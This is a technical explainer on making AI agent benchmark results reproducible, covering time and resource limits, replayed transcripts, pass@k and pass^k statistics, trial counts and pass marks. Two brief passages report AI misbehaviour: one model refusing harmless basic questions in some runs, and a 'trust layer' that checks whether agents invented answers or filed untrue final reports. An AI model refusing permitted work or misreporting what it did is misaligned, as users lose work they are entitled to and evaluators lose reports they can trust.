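Terminal-Bench 4.0 set new limits using Anthropic's method. Its maintainers ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources, then chose settings that didn't affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the best models rarely or never reach. Claude Sonnet 5 still ran out of time occasionally. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

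With a limit this generous, scores depend much less on the provider's speed. But an agent that takes seven hours can score as well as one that takes ten minutes, so evaluators have to report time and cost separately.

### Websites, screens and lost replies

Some parts of a test, such as live websites, are outside the evaluator's control. In the UniACE tests, Qwen3-30B's web-search score more than doubled when saved pages replaced the live web. Two teams that run a test on live websites several months apart can't expect the same result, even with identical computers.

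The speed of the interface can matter too. Agents that operate a desktop act on screenshots, and the usual software takes 2 to 3 seconds to carry out an action and return the next screenshot. Aggarwal and colleagues built a version that takes 2 to 28 milliseconds, so the screenshot often arrives before the program on the screen has responded. In one trial, the agent opened the "Save As" window, but the next screenshot didn't show it. The window appeared in another screenshot 5.8 seconds later, without any further action. Agents designed around slower systems may repeat an action that has already worked or spend extra time waiting, so a faster interface can make the whole task slower.

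The cua-speedrun project runs every agent on the same type of virtual machine to make such comparisons fair. It also tests whether each mouse and keyboard action reaches the program correctly, and these tests revealed errors in several widely used tools.

Some controls disappear if an agent is too slow, such as a prompt that appears briefly while a computer starts. Dong and colleagues propose a measure that counts opportunities to act instead of seconds:

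slack = (R − r + 1) / R

Here R is the number of opportunities before the control disappears, and r is the one on which the agent takes the right action. If there are five opportunities and the agent acts on the second, its slack is 0.8. If it misses them all, its slack is 0. Slack doesn't depend on the hardware, but real deadlines do, so Dong and colleagues also recommend reporting how often agents miss them on a stated machine. Results from *ComponentBench* support comparing efficiency by counting actions. Between runs, the average number of actions in successful trials changed by at most 0.4, while the average duration changed by up to 11 seconds.

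Running many trials at once saves time, but the trials may compete for processors, network capacity and the provider's request quota. Anthropic has also noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because model calls take longer when traffic is heavy. The company hasn't measured this effect, but it suggests running a suite at several times and on several days to average it out.

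An overloaded service may also lose a reply, leaving the agent unsure whether its action worked. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately creates this situation in 12 tasks by returning an unclear status for the first attempt to change something. Fifteen models attempted each task twice, once where the change had gone through and once where it hadn't.

| Situation | Tasks completed (of 180) |
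|---|---|
| Normal reply | 70 |
| Unclear reply, change had gone through | 67 |
| Unclear reply, change had not gone through | 14 |

An agent that assumes success will be right in the second situation and wrong in the third. In 235 of the 310 trials where an agent received an unclear reply, it did not succeed in checking the result or retrying the action. If a shop's refund service occasionally drops requests, an agent's score could therefore fall considerably, although a more careful agent would check for the refund before trying again.

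### Replaying recorded transcripts

Comparing hardware requires every machine to do the same work. Live agents make this difficult because one different token can turn a 20-step trial into a 60-step one. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a benchmark that replays recorded transcripts instead.

The recordings come from three models that worked on problems in public code repositories. During the test, each simulated agent sends the recorded requests in order and waits for the model to answer each one. After each answer, it pauses for a fixed time, typically about a second, in place of the original tool call. The next request always comes from the recording, so a different token in the model's answer can't change later requests.

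The benchmark repeats this with different numbers of simulated agents running at once. It measures how long each request waits for its first token, how quickly the rest of the reply arrives, and how much text the whole system processes. Each test lasts until at least 30 transcripts are complete and the system has run steadily for at least ten minutes. Buyers can then compare systems by output per megawatt, per processor or per dollar of rent.

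These results can't show whether an agent would succeed, because nobody grades the outcome and the model's replies don't affect what happens next. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) mentions a separate accuracy check, which stops a provider from gaining speed by lowering output quality. But a model can pass that check and still be bad at repairing software.

SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology* describes another replay benchmark with the same limitation. Its 393 published sessions record the timing and length of requests and which parts of a prompt repeat, but leave out the prompts, code and tool results. These omissions protect the privacy of the people who supplied the recordings and leave a grader nothing to check.

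Replay can't easily keep conditions constant for a live agent either. Suppose a recording of the refund task contains the shop's replies to an agent that looked up the customer first. If a new agent starts with the order number, the recording won't contain a reply to that request. A working copy of the shop's database can handle both requests.

### What to publish with a score

Anyone repeating a test needs to know how it was run as well as which model it used. The agent harness alone can have a large effect on the score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites differences of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified when only the harness changed. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that a direct comparison of models must fix or match conditions such as the harness, or measure them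 well enough to adjust for the differences.

The table lists what a second team needs.

| Part of the test | Details to publish |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider, temperature, reasoning setting and maximum length of output |
| Inference, if the evaluator runs the model | Engine and version, number format, type and number of GPUs, batch settings and any deterministic mode |
| Agent harness | Version, instructions, tools and rules for shortening long conversations |
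| Tasks and grader | Version numbers and the identity of the container image |
| Resources | Processors, disk space, guaranteed memory and kill limit for each task |
| Limits | Maximum time and number of steps, and whether waiting for the model counts |
| Load | Number of trials running at once, with dates and times |
| Outside services | Which were live, which were saved copies, and when someone saved them |
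| Failed runs | Number of infrastructure errors and timeouts, and the rule for repeating or excluding trials |
| Results | Number of trials per task, the score of each run and the transcripts |

Some developers already publish part of this. Buchanan and colleagues note that when Anthropic reported Claude Opus 4.6's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, it named the harness, gave a kill limit of three times the guaranteed resources, and said it ran 5 to 15 trials per task in batches at different times.

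The number of excluded trials is easy to overlook. Buchanan and colleagues removed trials with infrastructure errors, about 27% of the total, before analysing why agents failed. At that rate, an agent that passes 60% of its valid trials will score 60% if a team excludes the trials with errors and about 44% if it counts them as failures.

Evaluators should also avoid running different models on different machines. In AGIBenchmark, three people each ran five of the fifteen models, so a difference between two models may partly reflect where they ran. Zhu and colleagues therefore compare running times only within the same platform. Running every model on every machine would let evaluators separate the effect of the model from that of the machine.

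With the published details and stored trials, a second team can narrow down the cause of a different score. It can first regrade the first team's trials on its own machine. If the verdicts change, the grader or its software caused the difference. If they don't, the team can compare how many trials crashed or timed out in each setup, then repeat the affected tasks with more memory or time. A gap that remains after several runs with the same limits may come from the model's inference setup or an outside service.

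When a model is available only through a provider, evaluators can't see the hardware or the other requests in a batch, and the provider may change both without notice. They can still record the dates and response times of their runs, and spread the runs over several days so that the result doesn't depend on a single period of heavy load.

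## How many times should each task be run, and how are the runs combined?

Evaluators need more trials of each task to detect smaller differences between agents. On a suite of 500 tasks, two trials per task are usually enough to show that one agent is 5 percentage points better than another. A 2-point difference takes about nine, as Bjarnason and colleagues calculated from their repeated runs of SWE-bench Verified. The number also depends on how the evaluator combines the trials, because requiring every trial to pass usually gives a noisier score than averaging them.

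### Three measures

The mean success rate is the share of trials that pass, averaged over tasks. The metric pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. All three are equal when k = 1, which is why many papers call the mean success rate pass@1.

If an agent passes a task with probability p on every trial, and the trials are independent, then

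pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

If an agent succeeds on each run with probability p = 0.75, its chance of succeeding at least once in k = 3 independent runs (pass@3) is 1 − 0.25³ = 0.98, while its chance of succeeding in all three (pass^3) is 0.75³ = 0.42. The choice of measure therefore determines whether this agent looks almost perfect or unreliable.

For a whole suite, evaluators calculate the measure for each task and then average over the tasks. They can't work out pass^k from the suite's mean success rate, as these two small suites show:

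| Success rates of the two tasks | Mean | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 and 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.56 |

In the uneven suite, the task that always passes contributes 1 to the average and the other contributes 0.5³ = 0.125, so the average is 0.56. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general rule that when success rates vary, pass^k is at least as high as the mean success rate raised to the power k.

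The same thing can happen within a single task. Suppose the refund agent always succeeds when the shop's server is fast and succeeds half the time when it is slow, and the server is slow on half of all days. The probability that three trials all pass is 0.56 if they run on the same day and 0.42 if they run on separate days. An unexpectedly high pass^k on one task is therefore a sign that the trials aren't independent because they share some condition.

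### Estimating the measures from a few trials

Nobody knows an agent's true p. An evaluator runs the task n times, counts c successes and estimates p as c/n. The usual estimates of the other two measures are

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. If the refund task passes in 8 of 10 trials, there are 120 ways to choose three trials, and 56 of them contain no failure. The estimate of pass^3 is 56/120, or 0.47. Every group of three contains at least one success, because there are only two failures, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1.

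A simpler method raises the observed success rate to the power k, which here gives 0.8³ = 0.51. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that this estimate is too high on average, because it can count one lucky trial several times. For a task with p = 0.5 and three trials, the true pass^3 is 0.125, but the simpler method gives 0.25 on average.

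The formula with combinations is right on average, but its estimates vary widely when k is close to n. In an example from *AgentWorld* (2026), an agent that passes 8 of 10 trials gets an estimated pass^8 of 2.2%. With 7 successes the estimate would be 0, with 9 it would be 20%, and with 10 it would be 100%. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, its true pass^8 is about 17%, and only the estimate from 9 successes is close to that. An evaluator who wants pass^8 needs many more than ten trials per task, or a large number of tasks to average over.

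As *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, these formulas are valid only when earlier attempts leave nothing behind that affects later ones.

### Unit tests are not trials

The n in these formulas is the number of separate attempts by the agent. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes implementations that mistakenly use the number of unit tests applied to one attempt. They give a program that passes 4 of 10 tests a "pass@5" of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 a score of 1.0. Both programs failed, and their scores differ only because one has more tests.

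The refund task has four checks. An agent that refunds the whole $100 and reports that amount passes two of them, because it made only one refund and changed nothing else. If the checks are used as the counts, with n = 4 and c = 2, the formula gives a pass@3 of 100% for a trial that sent the customer $60 too much.

Jiang and colleagues measured the error on simulated agents with eight attempts per task. The mistaken scores were between 0.96 and 0.98, but they fell to between 0 and 0.13 when the team counted whole attempts and required every test in an attempt to pass. In a small trial on five real SWE-bench Verified tasks, an agent passed 80% of the tests on average but solved only one task.

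### Why a strict rule is noisier

A small error in p becomes a larger error in pass^k when p is high. The slope of pᵏ is k·pᵏ⁻¹, so a small error e in p produces an error of about k·pᵏ⁻¹·e in pass^k. At p = 0.9 and k = 8, the multiplier is 8 × 0.9⁷, or about 3.8. The true pass^8 is 0.43, but an evaluator who estimates p at 0.92 gets 0.51.

With 20 trials of a task whose true success rate is 90%, the standard error of the estimated rate is 6.7 points. Multiplying by 3.8 gives an approximate error of 26 points in pass^8, and Milletarì and Kundu's exact formula gives 28. A pass^8 estimate of 43% plus or minus 28 points is too imprecise to be much use for judging that task. Averaging over 100 similar tasks reduces the error in pass^8 to 2.8 points, compared with 0.7 points for the mean success rate.

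The multiplier shrinks at lower success rates. With k = 8, it falls below 1 when p is below about 0.74, but pass^8 is then under 10%, which leaves little to measure. By contrast, pass@k is steady for tasks that an agent usually passes and noisy for those it rarely passes.

The usual standard error formula can also overstate certainty when an agent passes every trial. After three passes in three trials, it gives a standard error of zero, even though an agent that sometimes fails is quite likely to pass all three. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri et al., 2026) recommends a Bayesian method instead, which gives a range of plausible success rates. If every rate from 0 to 100% is assumed equally likely before the trials, three passes in three trials give a 95% range of 40% to 99%.

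### More trials or more tasks

Milletarì and Kundu separate two sources of uncertainty in a suite's mean success rate. An agent can pass a task in one trial and fail it in the next, and some tasks are harder for it than others. With M tasks and n trials of each, the variance of the mean is

τ²/M + w/(M·n)

Here τ² is the variance of the true success rates across tasks, and w is the average of p(1 − p), which measures how much the result of a single trial varies. Only w is divided by n, so more trials reduce the error from variation between trials, but not the error from a suite that happens to contain unusually easy or hard tasks.

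Whether this matters depends on what the score is for. If it is meant to measure how well an agent does on these particular tasks, τ² drops out of the standard error, and enough trials will make the estimate as precise as needed. If it is meant to apply to other tasks of the same kind, τ² stays. The table shows both standard errors, in percentage points, for tasks whose true success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

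| Tasks | Trials of each | Total trials | Error for these tasks | Error for tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

With a budget of 500 trials, running 500 tasks once each gives a much better estimate of performance on similar tasks than running 100 tasks five times each. But a suite with one trial per task can't estimate pass^k, and good tasks take a lot of work to write.

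A common mistake is to treat every trial as a new task. In an example by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 trials of each, this gives a standard error of 2.5 points. The correct figure for tasks of this kind is 7.3, almost three times as large. The same formula extends to suites that cover several scenarios, such as retail and banking, each with its own tasks. But the formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample. If a team picked them because an earlier agent failed on them, more trials won't make them representative.

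Unequal numbers of trials cause a related problem. If an agent passes 9 of 10 trials of one task and 0 of 2 trials of another, pooling the trials gives 75%, while weighting the tasks equally gives 45%. The LessWrong post *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* reanalyses the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, where the number of trials varies widely between tasks. It weights tasks equally, measures uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random sets of whole tasks, and finds that the top two agents are statistically tied.

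### Detecting a two-point difference

Bjarnason and colleagues estimate the number of full runs each agent needs as

n ≥ 2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)²

where Δ is the difference to detect and σ is the standard deviation of the score between runs. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a 5% risk of declaring a difference that doesn't exist, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting one that does. Their median σ was 1.5 points. A 2-point difference therefore needs 2 × 2.1² = 8.8 runs, rounded up to 9, and a 1-point difference needs 36. With the smallest σ they observed, 0.7 points, 8 runs would be enough for the 1-point difference.

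This calculation applies to the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. To claim that an agent is 2 points better on tasks of that kind, an evaluator must also allow for the choice of tasks. Running both agents on the same tasks and comparing them task by task helps a great deal, because a hard task lowers both scores and mostly cancels out. The number of tasks needed is then

M ≥ 7.84 × (ω² + 2w/n) / Δ²

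where 7.84 is 2.8² and ω is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the true difference between the two agents. A σ of 1.5 points on 500 tasks implies that w is 500 × 0.015², or 0.1125. Suppose that ω is 10 points and that the tasks' own success rates have a variance of 0.1. Detecting a 2-point difference then takes this many tasks:

| Trials per task | Both agents on the same tasks | A separate set of tasks for each agent |
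|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,606 | 8,330 each |
| 5 | 1,078 | 4,802 each |
| 10 | 637 | 4,361 each |
| 20 | 417 | 4,141 each |

With 500 shared tasks, each agent needs 15 trials of every task, or 9 if the claim is only about those 500 tasks. With fewer than 196 shared tasks, no number of trials is enough. These figures depend heavily on ω, which an evaluator can estimate from a pilot run. If ω is 20 points, the minimum rises to 784 tasks, so 500 would be too few.

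*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) uses McNemar's test to compare how reliably two agents pass the same tasks. The test counts only the tasks that one agent passes in every trial and the other does not. If there are b such tasks for the new agent and c for the old one, the test statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c). With b = 40 and c = 20, the statistic is 400/60 = 6.7, which is above the 5% threshold of 3.84, so the improvement is unlikely to be chance. Because the test doesn't count an improvement from one success in three trials to two, the paper also compares the number of successes on each task, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

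### What repeated trials reveal

Bjarnason and colleagues ran every SWE-bench Verified task ten times, which let them estimate all three measures. The table compares the results for two of their agents with the results the same mean would give if every task were equally hard.

| | pass^5 | Mean | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| If every task had a 34.4% success rate | 0.5% | 34.4% | 87.9% |
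| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |
| If every task had a 63.5% success rate | 10.3% | 63.5% | 99.4% |

Real agents are much more consistent than they would be if every task were equally difficult. They almost always pass some tasks and almost never pass others, and their results on the rest vary by chance. Even so, of the tasks DeepSWE-preview solved at least once in five trials, it solved fewer than a third in all five.

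The gap is similar for agents that operate desktop programs. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that an agent based on GPT-5 had a pass@10 of about 78% on OSWorld and a pass^10 of about 36%. Part of the inconsistency came from vague instructions. When the team rewrote the instructions to spell out what the graders required, this agent's pass^3 rose from 45% to 58%. A low pass^k can therefore result from a badly written task as well as an unreliable agent.

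In Claw-Eval, Ye and colleagues made the simulated services fail on purpose. Each call had a set probability of returning an error or a response that was 2 to 4 seconds late, and the team raised it from 0 to 60%. pass@3 barely changed, but pass^3 fell by up to 24 points. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most resilient of the three main agents, with pass@3 falling from 81% to 77% and pass^3 from 71% to 57%.

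Ye and colleagues conclude that errors harm consistency much more than peak ability. Some of this difference comes from how the metrics are calculated. If errors cut an agent's success rate on a task from 95% to 80%, pass@3 falls by less than 1 percentage point, while pass^3 falls by 35. The scoring formula probably adds to the effect, because an agent has to earn the 0.2 points for robustness only when errors occur. For example, an agent with a completion score of 0.75 gets 0.80 and passes in an error-free trial, but gets 0.70 and fails if it recovers from only half the types of error. The experiment still shows that a pass@3 figure can hide a large loss of reliability.

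Better models don't necessarily have a smaller gap between pass@k and pass^k. On Claw-Eval's General tasks, Claude Opus 4.8's pass@3 was 10.5 points higher than version 4.6's, but its pass^3 was only 4.4 points higher. It solved many of the additional tasks only some of the time. A tracker run by Princeton University also reports a substantial gap for every model it covers.

Training can have the opposite effect. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on about 500 business tasks in five scenarios. Its mean success rate rose in every scenario, by 3.9 points (retail) to 14.5 points (banking support). The difference in pass@k was no longer statistically significant by k = 5 and had almost disappeared by k = 20, but pass^k was still higher after training. The training mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve sometimes. The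 success rate fell on 28 of the 104 banking tasks, even though the average rose.

### Consistency across different wordings

Repeating a task with identical wording can't show whether an agent would cope with a slightly different request. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle such variation using 136 families of simple questions, each with four versions of the same problem. Models answered in one turn without tools. Kelly and colleagues ran each of the 544 questions six times and estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each version in a family four times.

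| Model | Single try | Four tries at one question | Four tries at all four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. With the stricter rule, GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 grew from 6.6 points to 29.4.

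Most of the fall comes from requiring correct answers to four versions of a question instead of one. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures on the four versions were unrelated, its 93.8% would become 0.938⁴, or 77.4%, which is close to the actual 80.5%. Failing one version only weakly predicts failing the others, so testing only one would miss most of a model's weaknesses. On average across the 18 models tested, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right.

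The question writers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so these percentages don't describe simple questions in general. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly, but they didn't see the other versions, so there is no human score to compare with the 86%.

An agent suite can use the same method. The tasks in a refund family might differ in the item, the prices and the customer's wording, but share the same policy and required steps.

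### Choosing a measure

The mean success rate suits a tool that people use once per problem, such as a coding assistant that should repair the code correctly on the first attempt. It is also the easiest to estimate precisely.

pass@k suits work where several attempts are acceptable and someone can recognise a good one. A programmer might generate five repairs and keep one that passes the tests. It doesn't suit the refund task, because a failed attempt may already have sent out the wrong amount. pass@k is also useful for checking the tasks themselves. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many trials, the task is usually broken.

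pass^k suits agents that must do the same thing correctly every time. The value of k should come from the use. For a report that an agent prepares every month, pass^12 is the chance of a year without a mistake. A large k makes almost any agent look bad, since even a 99% success rate gives a pass^100 of only 37%.

*AgentWorld* describes pass^8 as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience, but this is true only if they all make the same request. In the uneven two-task suite above, three customers with the same request are all served correctly 56% of the time. If each customer's request is equally likely to be either task, the chance falls to 0.75³, or 42%. A shop with varied customers should therefore use the mean success rate raised to the power k to estimate its chance of serving k customers in a row correctly.

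pass^k can also favour an agent that succeeds less often. An agent that always passes half the tasks and always fails the other half has a pass^3 of 50%, ahead of the 42% for an agent that passes every task three times in four. The shop might prefer the predictable agent if it can send the other half of the requests to staff. Otherwise it will serve more customers with the one that passes 75%. Milletarì and Kundu recommend reporting all three measures, with their uncertainty, which would show both facts.

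### Crashed trials

How crashes are counted matters more under a strict rule such as pass^k, which requires all k trials to pass. Suppose an agent passes 90% of the trials that run properly, but 5% of all trials crash because of a fault in the test machine. Counting those crashes as failures lowers the mean from 90% to 85.5%, pass^3 from 73% to 63%, and pass^8 from 43% to 29%.

As in the rules for the three example tasks, evaluators who want to measure the agent alone should replace trials that crashed for reasons unrelated to the agent, but not trials that crashed because of something the agent did. Someone choosing a complete service may want to count all crashes, since a customer doesn't care which part failed. Evaluators can serve both readers by publishing both scores.

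Kelly and colleagues counted every run without an answer as a failure. Only 5 of 58,752 runs failed because of the evaluation harness, but refusals had a larger effect. Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer in 1.7% of its runs, nearly always because it refused, and counting these runs as correct would raise its 16-answer score from 63.0% to 67.4%. The team kept them as failures because a model should not refuse harmless, basic questions.

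### The cost of repeats

Bjarnason and colleagues' 60,000 trials used 25.6 billion tokens, or about 426,000 each. At that rate, comparing two agents on 500 tasks, with nine runs per agent, would take 9,000 trials and 3.8 billion tokens. A team can save money by starting with one or two runs and adding more only if the agents' scores are close. It should set the rule for adding runs in advance, because stopping as soon as the preferred agent is ahead would bias the result.

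Repeated runs also change which agent looks cheapest. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* defines cost per success as the total cost of all attempts, including failures and the effort of reviewing them, divided by the number of successes. Ye and colleagues apply a stricter version to Claw-Eval's General tasks, dividing the cost of three trials per task by the share of tasks the agent passed all three times.

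| Model | Cost per trial | pass^3 | Cost per task passed three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.63 | 70.8% | $2.67 |
| GPT 5.4 | $0.54 | 60.2% | $2.69 |
| GLM 5 Turbo | $0.11 | 57.1% | $0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.05 | 48.4% | $0.31 |

GPT 5.4 is cheaper than Claude Opus 4.6 per trial but slightly more expensive per task passed in all three trials. Gemini 3 Flash is by far the cheapest by both measures, but it fails at least one of three trials on more than half the tasks. The table doesn't include the cost of those failures to a user.

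## Where should the pass mark be set, and what does it cost in reproducibility?

A pass mark gives repeatable verdicts when few trials score close to it. If an agent's scores on a task cluster around 0.78 and the pass mark is 0.75, one run will pass and the other will fail in about two in five pairs of runs. The agent would nearly always pass at a mark of 0.60 and nearly always fail at 0.90, so the verdicts would rarely differ between runs, but an evaluator would learn little from them.

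### From a score to a verdict

Let p be the probability that a trial's score reaches the pass mark. Two independent runs disagree if the first passes and the second fails, which has probability p(1 − p), or if the reverse happens, which has the same probability. So

probability of disagreement = 2p(1 − p)

This is zero for an agent that always passes or always fails, and reaches its maximum of 50% when p is one half.

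Suppose the agent's scores on a task follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.78 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The last column shows how often a slightly better agent, with a mean of 0.80, would pass.

| Pass mark | Trial passes | Two runs disagree | Better agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 99.98% | 0.03% | 99.997% |
| 0.70 | 94.5% | 10% | 97.7% |
| 0.75 | 72.6% | 40% | 84.1% |
| 0.80 | 34.5% | 45% | 50.0% |
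| 0.90 | 0.8% | 2% | 2.3% |

Verdicts become unstable when the pass mark is close to the agent's typical scores. Strictness alone doesn't cause this, since a mark of 0.90 is stricter than 0.75 but gives far steadier verdicts. However, marks near the typical scores are also the best for detecting an improvement. The better agent's pass rate is 11.6 points higher at 0.75, 1.5 points higher at 0.90 and almost the same at 0.60.

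Averaging several trials before applying the mark makes the verdict more reproducible. The average of nine trials has a standard deviation of 0.05/√9, or about 0.017, so a mark of 0.75 is 1.8 standard deviations below the mean. Two sets of nine trials give different verdicts about 7% of the time, compared with 40% for two single trials. However, the average reflects the agent's typical performance, so an agent could pass despite an occasional very bad trial.

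Moving the pass mark doesn't make verdicts more reproducible when an agent's scores are all either very high or very low. If an agent scores 1 in 80% of trials and 0 in the rest, every mark above 0 gives the same verdicts, and two runs disagree 32% of the time. Claw-Eval's safety gate can produce this pattern, because one forbidden action reduces the whole score to 0.

The rule also has to specify whether a score exactly at the mark passes. Ye and colleagues describe a Claw-Eval pass as a score above 0.75 in one place and as a score of at least 0.75 in another. Floating-point rounding can also change the result in such cases. Python adds 0.7 and 0.1 to get 0.7999999999999999, so a trial that earns two rubric items with those weights would miss a mark of 0.8. Counting in whole points out of 100 avoids this.

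### Moving Claw-Eval's pass mark

To test whether their choice of 0.75 affected the results, Ye and colleagues applied six other pass marks to the stored scores. Each time, they ranked the models by pass^3, the share of tasks passed in all three trials, and compared the ranking with the original using Kendall's correlation. This is the share of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that are in opposite orders. It ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

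The 14 models in the main results form 91 pairs, so the correlations translate roughly as follows.

| Pass mark | Correlation with the ranking at 0.75 | Pairs in a different order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 9 |
| 0.65 | 0.87 | 6 |
| 0.70 | 0.89 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.93 | 3 |
| 0.85 | 0.82 | 8 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 12 |

Any mark from 0.70 to 0.80 would have given a similar ranking, although a few models would have swapped places. This comparison used the same trials for every mark, so it doesn't show how much the ranking would change in a new run. On the General tasks, a model's average score typically varied by 1.2 points from one trial to the next (one standard deviation). Six of the 13 gaps between neighbouring models are smaller than that, so the order of those models is uncertain whatever the mark.

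Ye and colleagues also varied α, the weight of completion in the score, from 0.5 to 1, with robustness taking the remaining weight. Rankings by average score hardly moved, with correlations of at least 0.93, but the pass^3 ranking fell to 0.78 at α = 0.5. Changing α has this effect because it moves the pass mark in disguise. Robustness was always 1 in the main runs, so a trial without a safety violation passed if its completion score was at least

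(α − 0.25) / α

At the published α of 0.8, the minimum task-completion score needed to pass is 0.69, which is lower than the pass mark of 0.75 suggests. Setting α to 0.5 reduces this minimum to 0.50, as does lowering the pass mark to 0.60, and the two changes give almost equal correlations (0.78 and 0.80). Setting α to 1 raises the minimum to 0.75, as does raising the pass mark to 0.80, and both changes give a correlation of 0.93. Varying α and varying the pass mark are therefore largely the same test, so their agreement adds little evidence that the rankings are robust.

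### How often five runs agree

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, measured how often real verdicts change. They ran five agents five times each on 50 tasks from *Agents' Last Exam*, which sorts scores into pass, partial and fail bands. A task counted as stable only if all five runs fell in the same band.

| Agent's model | Tasks that changed band | 95% interval |
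|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18% | 10% to 31% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22% | 13% to 35% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 24% | 14% to 37% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 28% | 17% to 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46% | 33% to 60% |

Five runs all agree much less often than two do. In the earlier example with a pass mark of 0.75, all five would agree only about 20% of the time. The graders didn't cause the changes between runs here, because when they were run five times on the same output, each task got the same verdict every time.

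Borderline scores don't seem to be the main cause either. On a larger set of 87 tasks, Sonnet 4.6's score barely changed between runs on most tasks but varied widely on a minority. The standard deviation was 0.007 on the median task and 0.350 on the tasks that changed band. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0 on a task about annotating clinical variants, so no pass mark could make those five verdicts agree.

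A single recorded pass is weak evidence in such cases. Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 of the 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them every time. When a task with a recorded pass changed band, its repeats scored 0.12 to 0.31 lower on average, depending on the agent. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since a pass can only change band by falling. Repeats of recorded failures scored higher in the same way, and the two effects almost cancelled out over the whole set. A suite's average can therefore be fair even when many of its individual verdicts would change on a second run.

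The share of unstable tasks was hard to reproduce. In one series of runs, 25.3% of Sonnet 4.6's 87 tasks changed band. In another, on 50 of those tasks, 23 (46.0%) did, compared with about 13 expected from the first series. Sediqin and colleagues conclude that five runs give only a sample of an agent's stability. Chance alone would seldom produce so large a gap, so something in the model's service or the environment may also have changed.

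Stability is one of four checks in the paper's "trust layer", which examines scores a benchmark has already recorded. The others are whether regrading confirms the pass, whether the agent worked out its answer instead of copying or inventing it, and whether its final report was true. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes on *Agents' Last Exam* met all four conditions, compared with 76 of 180 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Instability was the most common problem on Terminal-Bench, where 68 of the 180 passes changed to a failure in at least one run. A pass that misses one condition isn't necessarily wrong. For example, the rules also reject a pass if nobody can rerun its grader offline.

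### Marks that no agent can reach

If no agent can reach the pass mark, every run fails, so the verdicts are perfectly reproducible. Running the reference solution doesn't always reveal that the mark is out of reach, because the solution may use a better method than the one in the agent's instructions or share a mistaken assumption with the grader.

Liu and colleagues therefore use what they call an achievability probe. They solve every case by the method the instructions prescribe, then compare the resulting error with the tolerance. The probe revealed the four unreachable marks mentioned earlier and also led them to delete one case because they couldn't show that any solution would reach its mark.

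Suppose a task tells the agent to estimate the area under the curve y = x² between 0 and 1 by dividing it into ten strips with straight tops. A program that does this correctly will answer 0.335, which is 0.5% above the exact area of one third. If the grader allows an error of only 0.1%, it will fail every agent that follows the instructions and pass one that uses the exact formula instead. The probe would record the 0.5% error, and the author could then loosen the tolerance or ask for 100 strips, which would cut the error to 0.005%.

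A pilot run can also show where moving the pass mark would change the fewest verdicts. On Liu and colleagues' statistics task, which has 43 cases, the best runs of eight models scored 23, 34, 40, 41, 41, 43, 43 and 43. Any mark from 35 to 40 gives the same eight verdicts. A small change matters more on their circuit-simulation task. Two of the three models that passed solved 9 of 10 cases, so a mark of 10 would have failed both. Most of these results come from only one or two runs per model, and Liu and colleagues caution that the results don't show how the models would do under other marks. An evaluator who uses a pilot this way should fix the mark before testing the agents to be compared, because otherwise the choice could favour one of them.

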